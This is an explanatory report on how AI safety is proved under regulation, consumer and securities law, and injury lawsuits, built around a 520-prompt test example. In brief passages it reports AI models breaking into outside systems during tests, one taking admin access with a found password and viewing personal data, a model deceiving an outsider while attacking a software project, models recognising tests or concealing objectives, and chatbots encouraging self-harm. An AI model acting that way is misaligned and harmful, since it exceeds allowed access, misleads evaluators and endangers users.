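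Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim's criticism seems fair on the question of proof, because an agency would have to predict that a model will soon cause a specific kind of disaster, when no test can measure the model's rare failures well.

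| Regime | Who must show what | Main evidence | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The company: the drug works, and is safe for its use | Controlled trials and all reasonably applicable safety tests | No sale |
| REACH authorisation | The company: controlled risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no alternative | Safety data and an analysis of alternatives | No permission for that use |
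| US workplace limits | The agency: a significant risk, more likely than not | Health studies and risk estimates | No new limit |
| EU AI Act | The developer: reasons for accepting the risk. The Commission: grounds to intervene | Evaluations, a safety margin and a report | The release can go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | The developer: enough to gain approval | Tests by independent verifiers | No release |
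| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer: the model meets government standards | Tests by government evaluators | Depends on the standards and the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer: an adequate framework. Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk | Independent verification and audits | The release can go ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce: a foreseeable, imminent risk above fixed limits | Reports by registered evaluators, put to a judge | The release can go ahead |

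None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think that it is still unclear what any AI legislation would look like and that states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the disclosure laws for frontier developers that California, New York and Illinois already have.

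A deadline can move the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Under the proposal, the testers could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if they didn't finish in time. American drug approval once had the same kind of deadline, and thalidomide would have reached pharmacies if Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had not kept restarting the review period.

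### The case for making developers prove safety

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers argue that a developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong, while an agency may know only what the developer publishes. If the agency has to prove danger, a developer gains by not looking for problems. Supporters also argue that waiting for better evidence is risky because some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, cannot be undone.

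In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and can be counted, and AI companies control or fund much of the research. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s demanded better evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 ways to do so, including registers of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

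Even some politicians who reject strict bills accept part of this argument. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. But he wrote in his veto message that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

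Developers hold the evidence about their models, which is a good reason to make them produce it. But once they have produced all of it, this no longer justifies deciding against them if doubt remains. The justification then has to be that the harm could be irreversible, which is true only of some models and some dangers.

### The case for making regulators prove danger

Opponents reply that nobody can prove the absence of a risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives them an example from a cybersecurity benchmark, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them after several. So when a test finds no dangerous ability, a better test might still find one. On this view, a regulator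 that demands proof of safety can refuse any model it dislikes, and large companies will cope with that better than small ones.

Barnett and Thiergart draw the opposite lesson from the example. They think society should not rely on evaluations as its main protection, because the tests can miss an ability that an attacker, or the model itself, later uses. Both sides accept that tests can miss abilities, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences.

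Opponents also point out that delaying a model harms the people it would have helped, for example by speeding up medical research or catching software flaws. Drug regulation provides evidence for this. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs that were approved had cost no more than about 56,000 years.

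These figures show that slow reviews do harm, but they don't support moving the burden of proof. Congress sped up decisions by funding more reviewers, and drug companies still had to prove that their products were safe and effective. An AI regulator with enough skilled staff could also decide faster without moving the burden, though it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

The analogy with medicines has limits that support opponents of drug-style approval for AI. A drug has a stated use and a stable formula, so a trial can test a specific claim. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer may change it within weeks. If a regulator demanded a trial for each use, it would in effect ban most of them.

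The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The report says some developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, in effect assuming that the models had this ability because tests had not ruled it out.

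In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments speed up the supply of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting independent researchers. Their recommendations overlap heavily with those of Casper and colleagues, although the two papers' titles suggest disagreement. Few scholars on either side now defend letting developers keep their evidence private. It is harder to say what regulators should do about a dangerous-looking model while the evidence is still coming in.

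### Proof that rises with capability

As a compromise, regulators could require little proof for weak models and more for powerful ones, much as REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires more data on substances made or imported in larger amounts. They could do this by raising the loss ratio for more powerful models, which would give more weight to the harm from a wrong release.

Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a safe model does so half as often, and the regulator initially sees a 10 percent chance that the model is unsafe. On Kaur's formula, a loss ratio of 10 requires 211 clean prompts, so the developer's 520 would be enough. A ratio of 100 requires about 4,800, and a ratio of 10,000 about 14,000. A small test can therefore be adequate if the model can do only limited harm.

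The compromise works less well for the most dangerous abilities. The worst harms are rarer, and if an unsafe model causes such harm once in 100,000 prompts, the last figure becomes 1.4 million prompts, far above Kaur's practical ceiling of 100,000. More capable models are also more likely to recognise a test, so the evidence gets weaker as the requirement gets stricter. Clean prompts could never satisfy the rule for these abilities, so a developer would have to rely on safeguards, restricted access or a narrower use.

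The regulator also has to know how capable a model is before it can decide how much proof to demand. If the developer's own tests determine the model's tier, weak testing leads to lighter duties. Computing power is harder to disguise, which is why both the EU Act and the FRONTIER Act use it as a trigger. But it is a crude measure of capability, since better training methods can produce a dangerous ability without more computing, and a developer could stay just below the threshold.

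The EU's approach, a presumption that the developer can rebut, seems the best available. Regulators could presume that any model above the computing threshold has the dangerous abilities already found in comparable models. The developer could then prove otherwise or show that its safeguards are good enough. Regulators would also need the power to add a smaller model to the list of covered models when someone demonstrates that it is dangerous.

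With that presumption in place, the burden of proof could depend on the harm. Developers would always have to hand over their evidence. They would also have to persuade the regulator that a model is safe if a mistake could kill many people or could not be reversed. For ordinary harms, such as rude or inaccurate answers, the regulator would have to show a problem before restricting the model. This rule would still hold back some safe models, and a legislature that adopts it should say openly that it accepts this.

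### A regulator's decision on the 520 prompts

Under an approval system, the regulator should return the developer's application as incomplete, because one set of single prompts does not meet a standard like the FDA's, which calls for all the "methods reasonably applicable". The regulator should ask for the results from a positive control, from every other test of the same version, and from attacks by outside experts who know how the safeguards work. If the model might help someone make a weapon, the application should also include a trial that measures how much it helps people do so. The regulator should also run its own secret prompts, in case the model has learned to refuse the public ones.

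A court would probably uphold a refusal if the regulator had published its limit beforehand. The regulator could then write that the law allows one harmful output in 1,000, that the developer's evidence supports only one in 174, and that the next applicant will face the same rule. If it had published nothing, the developer could fairly ask why 520 prompts were too few and how many would have been enough.

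Where developers can release first, the same regulator would have no case for blocking the model, because a clean result is not evidence of danger. It could still use any power it had to demand the transcripts and test the model itself. In the EU, the Commission could ask how the developer concluded from 520 harmless answers that the systemic risk was acceptable, and how large a safety margin it allowed. A developer with no other evidence would have trouble answering, and the Commission could treat that as a breach of the duty to assess the risk, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

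## What developers must be able to back up when they speak to the public and investors

A regulator that cannot prove a model is dangerous may still be able to prove that the developer had too little evidence to call it safe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used this approach against advertisers for more than 50 years. It requires companies to have evidence, called substantiation, before they make factual claims to consumers.

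### A reasonable basis before the claim

The rule comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as numbing the nerves in burned skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but announced that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for their claims. As *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains, a claim without one is unlawful even if it turns out to be true. People assume that a company has grounds for its factual claims, so a company that is only guessing misleads them.

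The amount of evidence depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, which the FTC (1984) restated in a policy that still applies:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of gathering evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable

A reasonable basis has no fixed probability, because it depends on the consequences of a false claim and the benefits of a true one, which resemble the two sides of a loss ratio. A developer could probably advertise that its chatbot is rarely rude after 520 varied prompts with no rude answers, because a mistake would do users little harm. It could not advertise the model as safe for hospital patients on the same evidence. Health and safety claims generally need more support than others, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*.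 In 1984 the FTC required two well-controlled clinical trials from the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream.

A company that says it has a particular kind of evidence must have that evidence. A developer that claims "Tests prove our model is safe" needs tests that prove it, and 520 prompts aren't enough. If the claim is "No harmful output in 520 test prompts", the developer needs only that test result, unless customers would reasonably read more into the claim. If a survey showed that most customers took it to mean that experts had found the model safe, the developer would need evidence for that too.

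A developer must also have its evidence before it makes a claim. Suppose it advertises its model as safe on Monday and finishes its first adequate test on Friday. It broke the law on Monday, even if the test supports the claim. The FTC may still consider the later test when it decides whether to sue or how strict an order to seek. If the FTC alleges instead that the claim was false, evidence from any date counts.

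The agency therefore only has to show that the evidence the developer had when it made the claim was too weak to support the word "safe", which is much easier than proving that a model exceeds some limit on harm. If the developer had only the clean result on 520 prompts, that result would help the agency's case.

Advertisers need no evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person treats it as fact, such as a claim that a chatbot is the friendliest in the world. Developers might argue that "safe" is also puffery, but the argument would probably fail if the word appeared beside a description of tests and safeguards, because customers would take it as a conclusion drawn from them.

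### From accuracy claims to safety claims

Workado sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing and claimed it was more than 98 percent accurate on all kinds of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), it was about 53 percent accurate on non-academic AI text in testing. The tool's model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy. Workado had not built the model or checked how well it handled such text, according to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. A bank or hospital that builds on another company's model could make the same mistake by repeating the developer's test scores for a use the developer never tested.

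Truth in Advertising calls the result barely better than a coin toss. That comparison holds only if the tool also flagged about half of all human writing as AI. A tool that caught 53 percent of AI text and never flagged human writing would be quite useful, though still far from 98 percent accurate.

Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. Under the FTC's final order, the company may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence". It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The same condition would suit safety claims, since customers seldom see the evidence behind them.

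Texas had settled a similar case in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, to support that figure, people able to spot serious errors would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The state's attorney general thought the company's figures were probably inaccurate, but Pieces stood by them.

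States have since begun to challenge broader statements about safety. On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa's attorney general said OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages violence and suicide, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*.

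These are allegations, and harmful conversations alone would not prove that OpenAI misled anyone. With so many users, even a very low failure rate produces some terrible cases. The states would have a stronger argument if OpenAI's own records showed that it knew of a recurring problem while telling the public that the product was safe. OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect will help it most if it also said so in its marketing.

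The FTC is collecting records that would allow this kind of comparison at Anthropic and OpenAI. It launched an investigation in the summer of 2026 and has confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials as well as incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

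The FTC uses demands like these to gather evidence before possible litigation, so they do not mean that either company broke the law. But the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is interested in what the companies said as well as what their models did.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have a narrower rule for developers of the largest models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the rule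 would not cover ChatGPT's medical advice to one person.

The California law excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill contain the same rule and excuse. New York's original version prohibited only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading, and only in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers careless statements, wherever the developer makes them.

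Because of the excuse, a court would have to examine what the developer had grounds to believe, which is a different question from whether the model was safe. Suppose 100 developers each say that their model poses little catastrophic risk, and each has evidence that makes this 99 percent likely. On average one will be wrong, but that developer would still have a good defence, because it believed the statement and the evidence supported it.

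A developer can make a safety claim carelessly and still comply with the state rule if the claim turns out to be true. If its evidence leaves a 40 percent chance that its model is dangerous, and it announces that the risk is low, the statement still has a 60 percent chance of being true. A true statement breaks the rule only if it misleads people in some other way, such as by implying tests that never took place. Under the FTC's rule, the same developer would have broken the law whether or not the model was dangerous.

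Proving that a statement about catastrophic risk was false would often be as hard as proving that the model was dangerous, so a state attorney general would usually have a stronger case arguing that the statement was misleading because it left out doubts or bad results in the developer's own files. Anthropic's February risk report, which did not account for platforms where its classifiers were off, shows how such a case might go. If a court found the omission misleading, Anthropic could argue that it honestly believed the classifiers were running everywhere. The case would then depend on whether a careful company would have checked.

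None of the laws specifies how much evidence makes a statement reasonable, or which side must prove the excuse. Courts usually give that burden to the party that benefits from an exception, so the developer would probably have to show its grounds for the statement. The standard for reasonableness is also likely to rise as testing improves. In 2023, a developer that relied on 520 single prompts could say that others did the same, but that would be a weak defense today.

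The penalties are small. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the maximum first fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. But the Act leaves other legal duties in place, and its good-faith excuse would not protect a developer from the FTC.

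### Facts, opinions and warnings to investors

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so it must also comply with securities law. A company making such an offering files a registration statement, called an S-1, and is liable to investors if the statement contains an untrue or misleading claim about a material fact, even if the company believed the claim was true. Investors who sue over a press release or interview usually have a harder case to make, because they must prove that the company was reckless or intended to deceive.

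Opinions get more protection than statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had written that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" would be in a similar position if nobody had tried to break them.

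Courts disregard puffery, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously, but specific reassurances carry more legal risk. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing told the public that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Boeing already knew from an internal review that one of the aircraft's control systems posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the commission's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

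If a company's warnings are specific enough, they can protect it from liability for its predictions, but not for false statements about the present. A warning can itself mislead if it describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible privacy failures without mentioning one it had already found.

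Anthropic avoided that mistake in the S-1 it made public on 26 October 2026. It wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then viewed someone's personal information, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

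Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. That statement is true if Anthropic searched and found nothing, but it would mislead investors if the search was too weak to find much. Anthropic helped investors judge the statement by also warning that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing their objectives (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

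Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice. The wording supports part of his complaint. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a statement that is true whatever the size of the danger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more direct elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

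The three kinds of law can give different answers about the same claim, assuming that it matters to the people who read it:

| The developer's claim was | Consumer law | State laws on catastrophic risk | Securities law, for an S-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but without good evidence | Unlawful | Lawful unless misleading | Lawful as a fact; as an opinion, it may mislead about its basis |
| False, but honest and well supported | Can be unlawful as deceptive | Excused | Unlawful as a fact; usually lawful as an opinion |

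### Do these rules reward silence?

Critics can fairly object that a developer takes a legal risk whenever it publishes a safety result and a much smaller one when it publishes nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. The way courts treat puffery makes this worse, because a vague statement like "we care deeply about safety" is legally safer than a precise failure rate. The State of AI describes a similar dilemma for a company preparing a prospectus. If the company describes the danger as frankly as its staff do, it gives plaintiffs' lawyers a written concession. If it says less, its researchers' public statements will contradict it.

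If developers were liable for every estimate that proved wrong, few would publish any. The good-faith excuse partly solves this problem by protecting developers whose honest assessments turn out to be wrong, but it also lets some poor judgements go unpunished.

Mandatory reports are a better answer because developers can't choose to say nothing. When large developers release a new frontier model in California, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. California's legislature said voluntary reporting had been too inconsistent to protect the public. New York has the same requirement, and Illinois wants the summaries in machine-readable form to make them easier to check. Once a developer has to report, the ban on misleading statements discourages it from leaving out bad results.

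These reports leave large gaps. They cover only catastrophic risks, and a summary can be short. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July would probably not count as a "critical safety incident", because nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outsider, not its developer, so a company could legally leave a similar event out of its incident reports. The annual audit in Illinois may catch some omissions, but only those related to the duties it covers.

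### Wording that would survive

The developer in the running example could publish this sentence:

> On 1 December 2026, this version of our model gave no harmful output, under our published scoring rule, in one run of 520 public test prompts. The test is too small to rule out a harm rate below about one in 174 on similar prompts. It also does not measure resistance to skilled attackers or the risk of a catastrophe.

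The sentence cites specific evidence, which the developer can give the FTC if it saved the transcripts, scoring rule and model version before publishing. The sentence doesn't claim that catastrophic risk is low, so a state attorney general would have little to challenge. An investor would read a statement of fact with specific limits. Those limits remain accurate even if many of the prompts are similar, because that would only make the test weaker.

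The sentence would become misleading if the developer put it under the headline "Proven safe", since a qualification in the text does not cure a misleading headline. It would also mislead if the developer knew that another test of the same version had produced usable weapon instructions. A developer that wants to call the model safe enough for general use should say that this is its opinion, give the other evidence for it, and disclose the results that weigh against it. It should also withdraw or update the statement when it changes the model, because customers will assume that a claim on its website describes the product they are about to use.

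## How safety claims are judged when someone sues

A person who sues over an injury must prove more than a regulator does when challenging an advertisement. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each by a preponderance of the evidence. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must prove a defect instead of a breach, so in principle a careful developer can still lose.

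| Element | What the plaintiff must show | How the developer's evaluations can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had to guard against this kind of harm | A test that found the danger suggests the developer foresaw it |
| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable one would | Tests can show care, or reveal a feasible test it skipped |
| Defect | The design or warnings made the product unreasonably dangerous | Failure rates, and results from a safer version |
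| Causation | The breach or defect led to the injury | Comparisons of people with and without the model |
| Damage | The law compensates this kind of loss | Rarely relevant |

Defendants must prove their own defences, such as the user's share of the fault, but the plaintiff must normally prove everything else. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*.

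### What the developer could foresee

Whether a developer owes a duty often depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm. In one case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

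A developer's own tests can weaken that defence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in such collisions, and cheap fixes were available. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

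California and Florida now require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, so records showing that a company knew about a danger and ignored it are especially valuable to plaintiffs. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### The test nobody ran

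A developer can't prove it was careful just by showing that its competitors did no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed storm warnings. Many tugs had no radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

Fifteen years later Hand turned this reasoning into a formula. A precaution is reasonable, and skipping it is negligent, if:

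B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a $50,000 test of long conversations would lead to a fix that costs almost nothing and lowers the chance of a $10 million injury by one percentage point. The expected saving is $100,000, so a reasonable developer would run the test. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and P is hard to estimate for rare harms, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

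Matthew and Maria Raine make an argument of this kind in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their son Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, got a perfect score on OpenAI's single-prompt tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several messages. They also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing to a week to launch ahead of a competitor.

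If the Raines prove this, the second test would help them by showing both what the first one missed and that a better test was feasible. OpenAI could answer that it was not yet reasonable at launch to expect a method it adopted later. Jurors would then have to decide when a careful developer would have thought to test conversations, given that users hold conversations with the product.

### Is a chatbot a defective product?

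Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed technical evidence about the app.

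*Raine* has not reached a jury either. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say the shared issue is whether GPT-4o is defective (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). They filed four more suits in October and expect those to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

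California's rules on design defects are unusually favourable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer whose only evidence was 520 single prompts would have trouble showing how large the risk was. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A plaintiff could do so using the developer's own tests of a safer version that it decided not to release.

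Courts sometimes presume that a product was defective because it malfunctioned. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that had exploded, and left the state's presumption of defect in place. Such a presumption would be harder to apply to a chatbot. A car that explodes has clearly malfunctioned, but jurors may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply to a despairing user was a malfunction.

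### One cause among several

Plaintiffs usually have to prove causation at two levels. General causation means that the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation means that it did so in this case. When the evidence comes from studies of groups, experts often estimate specific causation from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it:

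Probability that the product caused the injury = (RR − 1) / RR

The probability that an exposure caused the harm exceeds 50 percent only if the relative risk is above 2, which the judges required in the Bendectin case. Suppose someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, and the victims sued the developer. In the study by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task as novices without it. If the same ratio applied to the weapon, there would be a 29 percent chance that the attacker needed the model. At the top of the study's interval, a ratio of 2.62, the chance would be 62 percent.

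Those are averages, and evidence about the individual can outweigh them. If the attacker's chat history showed weeks of failure that ended when the model supplied a missing step, a jury could reasonably find causation regardless of the average. The formula also assumes that the model never hinders anyone, and it leaves out injuries that the model hastened but that would have happened anyway.

Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits have little group evidence to start from, since researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to an unsafe chatbot. They therefore rely heavily on transcripts. OpenAI also relied on transcripts in its reply to the Raines. The company argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use.

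In most cases the plaintiff must show that the injury probably would not have happened without the model, though the model doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. If jurors thought there was a 40 percent chance that a person would have survived without the chatbot, the family would recover nothing. At 51 percent, the family could recover in full, apart from any reduction for other people's fault. Both sides therefore dispute evidence of other causes. In California's social media cases, the companies and the teenagers suing them have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

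The same conversations with a chatbot can also raise different causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. A state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal one concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

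Causation is easier to prove when medicine already explains the injury. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive. Doctors know that withdrawing such drugs can cause fatal seizures. The parents will probably still have to show that their daughter followed the schedule and would not have cut her dose in the same way without it.

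### What happened in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a jury decided a case about a car crash with several causes. George McGee had been driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have blocked its use on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

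Data from the car became important evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data recorded just before the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes. Tesla then found its copy and said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

The judge let Tesla cite SAE J3016, an industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, to support its argument that drivers had to supervise the system at all times. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had called the standard unfairly prejudicial. The jury heard about the standard and still held Tesla partly responsible.

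Jurors assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The 33 percent is a share of responsibility, not a probability. Before dividing the blame, the jurors had to find it more likely than not that Tesla's conduct had contributed to the harm.

Tesla has appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

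### Industry standards and a company's own rules

Hurwitz and Lu reviewed reported decisions in technology cases and found that following a standard almost never settles whether a company was careful, and ignoring one is rarely enough to prove carelessness. Judges ask what a party is using the standard to prove, whether the standard covers the defendant and the risk at issue, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. An expert who relies on a standard must also apply it by a reliable method. Testimony citing the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would not be admissible under Rule 702 if the expert could not explain how the framework bears on the failure that injured the plaintiff.

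A standard is persuasive largely because it records what an industry has learned from experience, including its accidents. Hurwitz and Lu point out that organisations are writing AI standards unusually early, before the industry has much experience to record, so courts are unlikely to treat these standards as a safe harbour. That seems right for technical questions such as how many test prompts are enough. A standard could still help a plaintiff show that a precaution was feasible, since other developers had already agreed on it.

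Statutes carry more weight, because breaking a safety law can itself establish a breach of duty if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. This doctrine is called negligence per se. In a motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, four of which included negligence per se claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

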